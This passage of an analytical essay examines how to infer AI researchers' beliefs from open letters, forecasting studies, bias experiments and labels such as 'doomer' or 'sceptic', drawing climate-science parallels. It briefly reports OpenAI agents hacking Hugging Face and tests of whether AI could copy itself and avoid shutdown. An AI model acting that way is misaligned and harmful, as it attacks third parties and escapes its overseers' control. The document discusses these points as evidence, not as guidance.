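The interviewees' fears varied as much as their motives. Phillip Isola, who studies machine learning at MIT, was most worried about military use. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, was angry about the low pay and psychological strain of online content moderators. Only a few shared the letter's concern with existential risk. Their views on regulation ranged from Perilli's, that outsiders should be able to scrutinise how companies train their models, to Koppel's, that it was not safe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4. Vardi and Isola both raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

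The signatories did agree that companies were developing AI too fast and that its development should not be left entirely to the free market. A reader would have been right to take their signatures as evidence of this.

The people who replied to Struckman and Kupiec may have been those most eager to explain their reservations. By then the letter had attracted heavy criticism, which gave signatories a reason to distance themselves from its more dramatic passages. The Future of Life Institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures before publication, so early signatories may have had different motives from the tens of thousands of people who signed later. The study also had no comparison group of researchers who declined to sign, so readers cannot tell from it how much more likely worried people were to sign.

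### What three open letters commit a signatory to

A letter's wording limits what readers can fairly attribute to its signatories. The three best-known letters on AI risk differ a good deal in this respect.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) combines detailed demands with guarded claims about the danger. Its main factual claim is that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The most alarming possibilities, such as losing control of civilisation, appear only in questions about whether we should take such risks, and the letter gives no probabilities. The demands include a public and verifiable pause of at least six months, a government moratorium if companies will not agree to pause, and safety protocols audited by independent experts. They also include new regulators, watermarks on AI output, liability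 for harm and public money for safety research.

Read literally, the letter committed its signatories to many policies but to almost no claim about how likely catastrophe is. Nine days later the institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which explained that the pause would not cover all AI research and that the answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. The number of signatures is also uncertain, because the institute's page lists 31,810, far fewer than Struckman and Kupiec reported.

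In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a one-sentence statement. It said that the world should make reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "a global priority", as with nuclear war and pandemics. According to the preamble, as reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the aim was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. Signatories committed themselves to the view that the risk is real enough to deserve serious effort, but not to any particular measure.

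The people who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk did not say that extinction was likely. Someone who gives nuclear war a 10% chance and a loss of 100, and extinction from AI a 1% chance and a loss of 1,000, expects the same loss from each. He could reasonably give both the same priority while thinking nuclear war ten times as likely. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) has the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Readers can easily read that as a comparison of the two risks, but the sentence that people signed compares only priorities.

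Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the statement and carried on building more powerful systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) still describes him as a leading proponent of AI acceleration. These positions can be consistent, since a person can take a risk seriously and doubt that slowing down would reduce it. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare. He may have come to think that the danger was greater, that slowing down would be more useful, or both, but his change of position doesn't show which.

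"Pacing the Frontier" appeared later that month. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, made this clear by describing tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the same request as a demand for a slowdown.

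Some signatories did want a slowdown. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan. Another OpenAI employee wrote that they were not in favour of stopping. All three could sign because preparing tools costs much less than using them. With L at 1,000 and r at 10%, cutting C from 2 to 0.1 lowers the minimum p at which a measure is worth supporting from 2% to 0.1%. A modest request therefore attracts more signatures, but each one is weaker evidence that the signatory thinks the danger is large.

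The text describes "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, which is a more specific technical claim than either of the 2023 letters makes. It is fair to attribute this claim to the signatories, though "real" could mean 1% or 50%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI is very likely to cause human extinction, welcomed the claim but objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He thought readers would take the phrase to mean models that break out of test environments, while signatories might mean machines that replace humanity.

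Zvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous on purpose and defends it, because it let people sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face". But he also concludes that the letter shows "unmistakably" that many employees are terrified. If people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks, their signatures don't show that they are terrified. Gao's comment is much better evidence of what Gao believes.

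### Asking about beliefs separately

A study can ask people separately what they believe and what they recommend, instead of inferring their beliefs from their recommendations. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, asked about beliefs directly in the spring of 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this project, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were experts in the field suggested by the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events on many subjects, and the other two were experts in the field.

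Over eight weeks, the concerned and sceptical groups read background material, debated and estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, to a population below one million or an economy below $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the gap.

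The researchers also looked for *cruxes*, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, the answer would narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points on average. Sceptics tended to say that real demonstrations of this kind would persuade them more than theoretical arguments.

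The groups agreed about much else. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as halving the human population or making people's lives very bad. They disagreed mostly about speed. The median date given for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Someone told only that a participant was an "AI sceptic" could easily have assumed that he doubted AI would ever become powerful.

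One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Under the decision rule, he is right only about low-cost measures. With L at 1,000 and r at 10%, the expected benefit is 1 if the probability is 1%, and 25 if it is 25%. People who hold either estimate should support a measure that costs 0.5, but only those who hold the higher one should support a measure that costs 10. A requirement to report safety incidents might well have a low enough cost for both groups to support it, but a long ban on development probably would not.

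Asking for a probability does not fully separate beliefs from policy, however. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk. Their forecasts of catastrophe depended partly on what they expected governments to do. Suppose two researchers agree that the danger is 20% without strong safeguards and 5% with them. If one thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will impose such safeguards and the other thinks there is a 20% chance, the first will forecast an 8% risk and the second 17%. They disagree only about politics, though their forecasts make them appear to disagree about the technology. Asking both for the risk under a stated policy would avoid this confusion and produce the p used in the decision rule.

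Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed, and most of the sceptics were not AI specialists, so the figures don't show how opinion was divided among AI researchers, even in 2023. The team also found that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* offered a simpler explanation, which is that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument because they have to explain why the past is a poor guide.

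*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint essay by the AI 2027 and "normal technology" teams, sets out eleven points of agreement. The first five are mainly predictions, and most of the rest are recommendations. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote a first draft from conversations with both sides, and the others revised it until each was satisfied that it represented their views.

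Some of the predictions are conditional, which helps show where the two teams disagree. Both define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade. They therefore disagree less over the word "normal" than they seem to, but their forecasts differ on how likely strong AGI is to arrive that soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would require a long period of learning from use in the real world.

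The teams also agree on some observations but disagree about what follows from them. Both think AI may match or beat human experts by 2027 or 2028 on all the standard tests that developers cited in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would be weak evidence that AI could do the corresponding jobs, because they think the tests measure real work badly. AI 2027 accepts that there is a gap between test scores and job performance but considers it smaller.

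Both teams want more research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is helpful but expect other ways of controlling AI to provide much of the protection. The AI 2027 team thinks it is essential because they expect those other controls to fail once AI is far more capable than people. An observer who knew only that someone supported more alignment research could infer almost nothing about which of these beliefs that person held. The teams had looked for measures that made sense in any plausible future. If nearly everyone supports a measure whatever they expect, support for it has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

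The two teams did not agree on everything. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, disputes six of their claims. Three are about the technology: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on the speed of progress, and that superintelligence is either impossible or nearly meaningless. A fourth, that people can manage the risk by controlling AI without aligning it, is about how well a safety measure would work. The other two are recommendations to give "speculative" risks a low priority and not to prepare for dangers that aren't immediate enough. Someone who knew only that both teams wanted audits, disclosure and more alignment research could not have guessed any of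 these disagreements.

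## How policy views can influence research findings

People who think AI is dangerous often favour restrictions for that reason. But researchers' existing support for restrictions, or opposition to them, can also change their estimates of the danger. It can affect what they study and how, how they interpret the evidence, or how much evidence they require before stating a conclusion. Bias in choosing methods or interpreting evidence is a fault even when it is unintentional. If many experts share the bias, their errors also become more alike, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Many philosophers think, however, that values can legitimately influence how much evidence to require.

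### Seventy-three teams with the same data

The best evidence on choice of method comes from outside AI. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 161 researchers in 73 teams tested a well-known social science hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policies. Every team received immigration figures for 31 countries and answers from a long-running international survey, which asks six questions about the government's role in areas such as health care, pensions and jobs. The teams first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect. They then designed their own statistical models and submitted a plan before running them. Everyone who finished would be a co-author whatever they found, so they had little reason to chase a striking result.

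The teams produced 1,253 estimates. A little over half were statistically indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew a separate conclusion for each measure of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

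Breznau and colleagues examined 107 features of the analyses and the people who did them, but 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained. Neither the researchers' expertise nor their prior attitudes to immigration were significantly associated with the results. Breznau and colleagues concluded that most of the variation came from many small, idiosyncratic decisions.

Some of the spread also arose because the teams were not all answering quite the same question. Engzell (2023) points out in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams could choose between different measures of immigration and six measures of policy support, and that immigration might affect support for pensions and for unemployment benefits differently. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer in *Reply to Engzell* that they wanted to imitate a situation in which social scientists often find themselves,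 where they have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell's point makes the spread less alarming, but someone reading the published research on immigration would face the same mixture of questions.

### Did the teams' views on immigration matter?

The organisers asked each participant before the analysis began whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) later used these answers to class 31 teams as pro-immigration, nine as anti-immigration and 31 as moderate.

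Each estimate is the change in support for social policy, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in immigration. The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, so the raw gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was only 0.033. The gap grew to 0.085 after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' disciplines, skills, experience and size.

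A gap of 0.085 standard deviations is small in absolute terms, but most of the estimates lay so close to zero that it would move a team from the 16th percentile of the results to the 63rd. The size of the gap is also very uncertain, since the standard error implies a range of roughly 0.02 to 0.15.

Five design decisions together account for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap:

- whether to combine the survey answers into one measure
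- whether to count the immigrants living in a country or each year's net arrivals
- whether to model the grouping of the data by country and year
- whether to use every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive results. Other participants rated descriptions of the models without knowing which teams had built them or what results they had produced. On average, they rated the models from both groups lower than those from moderate teams.

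Borjas and Breznau explain that the 2022 paper found no such effect because its main regression included both the teams' attitudes and their design decisions. If attitudes affect the results through the design, holding the design fixed removes the effect the analyst is looking for. Similarly, comparing smokers only with non-smokers whose lungs are equally damaged would hide much of the harm of smoking.

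This is a good objection to that regression, but it can't be the whole explanation. The 2022 paper also reported simple correlations between attitudes and results, without holding any design decisions fixed, and these were not significant either. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that the larger effect appears only after adjusting for discipline. They defend the adjustment by arguing that each discipline teaches its own methods and may also shape its members' politics.

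Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, dispute Borjas and Breznau's finding of bias. Borjas and Breznau had categorized the research teams by discipline, and a few categories contained only one team. The model attributes anything unusual about such a team to its category, so the team's results don't help estimate the effect of attitudes. According to Auspurg and Brüderl, this effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which went against the hypothesis of bias. Once they restored these estimates, the effect was no longer significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that sides with them, quotes their finding that attitudes had no significant effect in 81 of 84 models. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 models and found an effect in 88% of them, though by a lenient standard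 of significance. Their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, calls the charge of a coding error "simply false" and notes that they had been open about the small sample.

Each side chose which alternative models to run, so neither percentage is conclusive. But the effect is weak evidence of bias because it depends on how the analyst groups disciplines, and partly on nine teams. It is also unclear which result a pro-immigration researcher would want. One commenter on the blog post has libertarian friends who favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare programmes.

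Even if Borjas and Breznau are right about the bias, it hardly affected the group's overall answer. They estimate that pro-immigration teams' results were 0.027 higher than those of moderate teams, and anti-immigration teams' results were 0.057 lower. Averaged over all 71 teams, these differences nearly cancel, leaving a shift of about 0.005. If every team had been pro-immigration, the shift would have been 0.027, and agreement among the teams would not have revealed it.

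### Economists' politics and their estimates

A larger body of evidence comes from published economics. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) inferred the politics of some American economists from their campaign donations and petition signatures. Of the 238 who had both donated and signed, 164 leaned left by both measures, 73 leaned right by both, and one had an unclear donation record. The petitions an economist signed were therefore excellent evidence of which party they preferred.

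They then trained an algorithm to predict these leanings from phrases in the economists' papers, and used it to estimate the politics of economists who had neither donated nor signed. They compared its predictions with the results of nearly 200 papers on quantities that matter for policy, such as the effect of a minimum wage on employment. Economists whom the algorithm placed further right tended to report results that favoured less government intervention.

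Jelveh and colleagues' main example is the income tax rate for top earners. The best rate depends on an elasticity, e, which measures how strongly these people's taxable income responds to the tax. In a standard model the best rate is 1/(1 + 1.5e), so a typical estimate of 0.31 implies a top rate of 68%. The predicted elasticity is 0.35 higher for the most right-wing economist in this literature than for the most left-wing, which lowers the best rate from 84% to 58%. Jelveh and colleagues calculated this difference from the average relationship between economists' politics and their findings across several literatures, so the two rates show how large the effect could be and don't come from two actual studies.

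As a check, the researchers looked at less politically significant quantities, such as the value of recreational areas, and found no significant correlation with economists' politics. This makes it less likely that right-leaning economists use methods that give higher numbers for everything.

The correlation could also arise because research changes economists' politics. Someone who finds that high taxes do a lot of damage may start voting Republican. Jelveh and colleagues therefore predicted each economist's politics from the first half of their papers, and the correlation remained. This weakens that explanation, but an economist could have formed both their politics and their view of taxes as a student. The team also guessed most economists' politics from the wording of their papers. When they used only economists with known donations or signatures, 31 results remained, too few for a reliable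 estimate. The researchers tentatively favour the explanation that political preferences lead economists to particular findings, consciously or not, but say they cannot show causation.

### Judging the same work by its conclusion or its author

Experiments can show more about how researchers read evidence, because the experimenter can change one thing and keep the rest the same. Borjas and Breznau describe two such experiments. In one, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. Some read that the activists had better well-being than other students, while others read that they had worse. Left-leaning reviewers rated the manuscript more highly when the activists had better well-being. In the other, Norwegian researchers evaluated an invented study on relations between majorities and minorities. They judged the same design to be better when the study's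 conclusion suited left-liberal views.

Reviewers are sometimes right to let a study's conclusion affect how they judge its method. Most people would rightly look harder for mistakes in a study that claimed to demonstrate telepathy. But if reviewers are easier on results they expect, more of those results are published, and the journals partly reflect what the field already believed. An outsider who treats expert opinion and published papers as separate evidence of consensus is then partly counting the same opinion twice.

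A well-known name can have a similar effect. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to evaluate statements by prominent economists. Without telling the participants, they randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream source, to a less mainstream one with a different ideology, or to nobody. Participants agreed significantly less with a statement attributed to a less mainstream source than with the same statement attributed to a mainstream one. They also agreed less when it had no source.

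Because Javdani and Chang assigned the names at random, the names must have caused the difference. They interpret it as ideological bias, but hostility to unorthodox economists can't explain why anonymous statements also got less agreement. Respect for authority probably explains part of it. LISER's *Are economics students more influenced by source authority than argument substance* summarises a later experiment in which the two economists looked at authority directly, with 2,735 economics students in 10 countries. Whether the cause is ideology or deference, economists who endorse a statement are partly endorsing the person who made it, so their agreement is less independent than it looks to someone counting experts. However, the experiment with economists measured agreement with short statements, and economists may take more care with their own research.

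### How much evidence is enough

Policy views can also affect what a researcher concludes without affecting how likely he thinks a claim is. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument, which philosophers now call the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. It goes roughly as follows:

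1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore have decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone should want more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.
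5. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work.

Researchers who agree on the probability that an AI system is dangerous can still be counted on opposite sides if they weigh mistakes differently. Suppose each must call the system either dangerous or safe. Let M be the harm from calling a dangerous system safe, and F the harm from calling a safe one dangerous. A researcher who wants to minimize the expected harm from a mistake should call the system dangerous if his probability that it is dangerous exceeds F/(F + M). If he considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 10%. If he considers a false alarm four times as bad as a missed danger, it is 80%.

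Two researchers with these standards could both put the probability at 40%, but one would call the system dangerous and the other would call it safe. They would disagree only about which mistake is worse, but the public would think they disagreed about the technology.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let the people who must act on it decide whether that is enough. Scientists don't know every use others will make of a result, and the same confidence that a vaccine is safe might be enough for farm animals but too little for children. If the two researchers followed Jeffrey's advice, both would report 40% and the apparent disagreement would disappear.

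Rudner had already considered the proposal that scientists report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 40% has still accepted the hypothesis that 40% is the right figure, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. If so, Rudner's argument fails logically, but practical difficulties remain.

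Scientists who advise governments have to put their results in a form that others can use. Katie Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that, for this reason, advisers can't avoid value judgements. For example, an adviser may have to choose between "likely" and "about as likely as not" when his opinion is vague and lies near the boundary. He will have to consider whether it would be worse to alarm people or to reassure them.

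A probability depends on many earlier decisions. Heather Douglas made this point in 2000 with studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists in these studies examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Suppose 20 slides out of 100 clearly show a tumour and 10 are borderline. A pathologist anxious not to miss a hazard might report 30 tumours, and one anxious not to raise a false alarm might report 20. Anyone who later calculates the probability that the chemical causes cancer will start from one of these numbers.

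The pathologist could in principle report a probability for each borderline slide. But a whole study involves hundreds of such decisions, and Breznau and colleagues found that many are so minor that researchers don't notice making them. Jeffrey's advice is therefore easier to follow at the end of a study than throughout it. It is still good advice for anyone surveying experts, because asking for probabilities removes at least the last and most visible effect of the experts' values.

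Douglas, whose chapter *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* argues against keeping values out of science altogether, allows them to affect how much evidence a scientist demands but not to replace evidence. For example, a researcher may demand strong proof that an AI system is safe because a mistake could be catastrophic, but may not conclude that it is unsafe because doing so would help the case for a pause. An outsider who hears only the researcher's conclusion can't tell which of these the researcher has done.

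### AI researchers' knowledge, wishes and jobs

In AI, the closest evidence comes from a survey by Field, who found that the beliefs of his 111 respondents fell into two clusters. People in the first, which he calls "AI as controllable tool", tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. Respondents who leaned toward the tool view also tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety research. The clusters describe tendencies, and many respondents combined beliefs from both.

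Field reports that 77% of experts (78% in his abstract) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone who put the risk at 1% could easily agree, so the figure doesn't show that most experts think a catastrophe is likely. The abstract also says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well.

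Respondents who knew more about safety research were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research. That may be true of some sceptics, but the correlations are modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that others overstate the risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

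The same pattern would appear if worry led people to read about safety, or if people's jobs determined both what they read and what they believed. Suppose ten safety researchers all know the literature and nine of them are worried. Another 100 researchers include 20 who know the literature, and half of those who know it and half of those who don't are worried. Then 19 of the 30 people who know the literature are worried, or 63%, compared with 50% of those who don't. Familiarity is correlated with worry in this example even though it has no effect on anyone.

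Respondents' jobs could plausibly have influenced their views in Field's sample. On a five-point scale, safety researchers gave the statement that others overstate catastrophic risks an average of 1.6, while academics gave it 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Employees of AI companies have a financial reason to think their companies' products are safe, and employees of safety organisations have a financial reason to think the danger is serious. But people also choose jobs that fit what they already believe. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, and most came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study, so they may not be typical of safety researchers generally.

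The correlation between people's technical beliefs and when they want AGI is just as ambiguous. Someone may want to delay AGI because he doubts that people could switch it off. Alternatively, he may doubt that they could because he dislikes the idea of AGI, or he may have taken both opinions from his colleagues.

Field included one randomised test, in which each participant read one of four short texts. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts were too small to show that any of them had an effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect, and reading one excerpt does not make someone familiar with a literature. But the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, few of whom were AI specialists,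 hardly changed their estimates in eight weeks of reading and debate. This counts against the idea that sceptics mainly need to read more. A better test would survey researchers when they begin their training and again years later, to see whether their worry came before or after their reading, their jobs and their views on policy.

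## How labels sort dissenting researchers

Most readers infer a researcher's beliefs from a label such as "doomer" or "sceptic" rather than learning them one claim at a time. When a researcher takes a public position, such as opposing a pause in AI development, someone assigns him to a camp. Readers assume he holds the beliefs they associate with that camp, for instance that AI is harmless. They then discount his opinion or count it on the wrong side of the technical question.

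Suppose 100 researchers publicly oppose a pause. Seventy think the danger is slight, and thirty think it is serious but expect a pause to make it worse. If a journalist calls them all "accelerationists", readers who take the word to mean "unworried" will be right about most of them, which helps to explain why such labels last. But those readers will wrongly count the other thirty as unworried. These errors all run in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. Each also distorts the count more than leaving the researcher out would, because it adds to the unworried side as well as taking from the worried side.

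Labelling can also make a stereotype more accurate among the researchers the public hears from. Suppose 100 researchers oppose a pause, of whom 70 think the danger is slight and 30 are worried. The stereotype that opponents think the danger is slight fits 70% of them. If 20 of the worried opponents keep quiet to avoid the label, the stereotype fits 70 of the 80 who remain visible, or about 88%.

Political scientists use the term "ideological sorting" for the forcing of opinions into exclusive groups. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, warn that it makes people easier to stereotype and leaves less room for positions that cut across the groups. Less sorting means more "surprising validators", people who unexpectedly agree with the other side. Their testimony is especially useful to outsiders. For example, an opponent of a pause who says that loss of control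 is likely can't be saying so to win support for a pause. Readers who assume that nobody who opposes a pause believes this lose some of the best evidence available to them.

### What the labels cover

The word "doomer" covers at least three views. One is that AI might cause human extinction and that this is worth guarding against, even if it is unlikely. Sam Altman endorsed something like this when he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. Another is that extinction is probable, as Nate Soares believes. A third is that AI development should stop. *The AI safety debate*, in The Indian Express, reports that David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wanted an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" on the most advanced AI.

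People can hold any of these views without the other two. Someone might want a halt to protect jobs, or think extinction is probable but a halt is impossible to enforce. Suppose that 60 out of 100 researchers think extinction is worth guarding against, 15 think it is probable and 10 want a halt. A headline about "60 doomers" would lead many readers to believe that 60 researchers expect extinction, when only 15 do. A critic who used the word only for people who want a halt could argue that just 10 of the 100 are worried.

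Some writers define the camp by a supposed motive. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a newsletter article hostile to the people it describes, applies "doomer" both to activists who would halt AI and to companies such as Anthropic that want to develop it more slowly. It argues that they are united by wanting to be in charge, though it grants that most of them sincerely believe in the danger. A charge about a researcher's motives is harder to disprove than one about his beliefs, which he can answer by stating what he believes.

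"Accelerationist" also combines separate claims, one about AI's danger and one about competition. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, a Spanish guide to the dispute, compares AI to a car speeding towards a foggy bend. Accelerationists think that the cliff beyond the bend is an invention, and also that a Chinese car will overtake anyone who slows down. Someone could believe the danger is real and still want to stay ahead of a competitor they trust even less.

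An AI "sceptic" may doubt that AI will become very capable, that it would be dangerous if it did, or that a particular safety policy would help. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio doubts the first. He thinks there is little evidence that AI is approaching human-level general intelligence. But he wants developers to consider social harms in the safety analysis of any AI system intended for public use, and he thinks people's misplaced faith in unreliable systems is a great danger. A reader who assumed that sceptics oppose safety measures would misunderstand him.

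Climate researchers and journalists have argued over such labels for much longer. According to *Correlates of climate change skepticism*, writers have used "denier", "contrarian", "dissenter" and "sceptic" interchangeably for members of the public. *The List Goes On ... and On ... and On* (Yale Climate Connections, 2012) asks whether one word can suit both Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist, and Marc Morano, a political campaigner. A journalist writing for Discover asked readers how to tell a climate sceptic from a climate denier and received more than 500 comments, with little agreement among them.

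Some scholars define denial so broadly that a person can accept all of climate science and still count as a denier. *Counteracting climate denial* distinguishes three kinds. Literal denial is the claim that the planet is not warming. Interpretive denial means accepting that the climate is changing but not that this is a crisis. Implicatory denial means rejecting the psychological, political or moral implications. Evidence can refute literal denial, but whether climate change is a crisis depends partly on values, and its political implications depend on them even more.

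*Foundations of climate change denial*, a review of research on organised opposition to climate science, includes "policy denial" among the main themes. It describes a study of 255,499 documents from 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs, which sorted their claims under five headings, including that global warming is not happening and that climate solutions won't work. This grouping makes sense for think tanks, which often turn to a new argument when an old one fails, but it is a poor way to classify an individual researcher, since an engineer may doubt that a solution will work because he has studied it.

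The climate scientist Judith Curry has objected to being put in this wider category. In January 2017 she appeared on Tucker Carlson's television programme, and The Atlantic treated the interview as an example of a new climate denial that resembled the old one because both were "excuses for inaction". Curry (2017) replied that she was still trying to work out what she was supposed to be denying. She dissents on one technical question, because she thinks natural variation may explain more of the recent warming than most of her colleagues do. But the article classified her by what her views might excuse, which grouped her with people who deny that the planet is warming at all.

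### Roger Pielke Jr. and the cost of disasters

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist then at the University of Colorado, accepted that greenhouse gases were warming the planet and supported a carbon tax. His best-known technical claim was that storms and floods were costing more each decade because more people had more property in their path. Once he adjusted for population and wealth, he could find no increase in losses caused by climate change. A 2012 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reached a similar conclusion, though it did not rule out some influence from climate change.

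In 2013 Pielke told a US Senate committee that there was little evidence of a long-term increase in hurricanes, floods, tornadoes or droughts. Opponents of climate policy quoted him. In 2014 John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, published a six-page document criticizing Pielke's statements about drought as misleading and outside mainstream scientific opinion. When Pielke wrote about disaster losses for the news site FiveThirtyEight that year, many readers and scientists objected, and the site published a reply by the climate scientist Kerry Emanuel. Emanuel argued that records of damage are too short and erratic to show a trend reliably, so the absence of a visible trend does not mean the risk has stayed the same.

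In 2015 the congressman Raúl Grijalva asked seven universities about the funding of researchers who had testified on climate, including Pielke. Grijalva said he was looking for undisclosed conflicts of interest, but later conceded that his request for the researchers' correspondence had gone too far. Pielke said he had never received money from fossil fuel companies. In a 2016 Wall Street Journal article, he described himself as a "climate heretic" and said the attacks had driven him out of climate research.

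Pielke's critics had a serious technical objection. If Emanuel was right, Pielke's evidence could not support much confidence that disasters were not getting worse. They also had reason to worry about how politicians used his work. But Pielke agreed with most of them that people were warming the planet and that governments should tax carbon, and neither objection concerned those questions. Anyone who counted him as a "sceptic" would have wrongly recorded him as rejecting the consensus.

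### Climate scientists who favoured nuclear power

In December 2015, during the Paris climate conference, James Hansen, Kerry Emanuel, Ken Caldeira and Tom Wigley published an article in the Guardian in favour of nuclear power. All four were prominent climate scientists, and Hansen had warned the US Senate about global warming in 1988. Power Line's *Civil War on the (Climate) Left* (2015) reproduces their main technical argument. They thought that plans to run the world entirely on renewable energy made unrealistic assumptions about how to cope when the wind dropped or the sun went down, and that some relied on unsustainable amounts of biomass and hydroelectric power. They thought renewables could replace fossil fuels far more easily with plenty of nuclear power alongside them.

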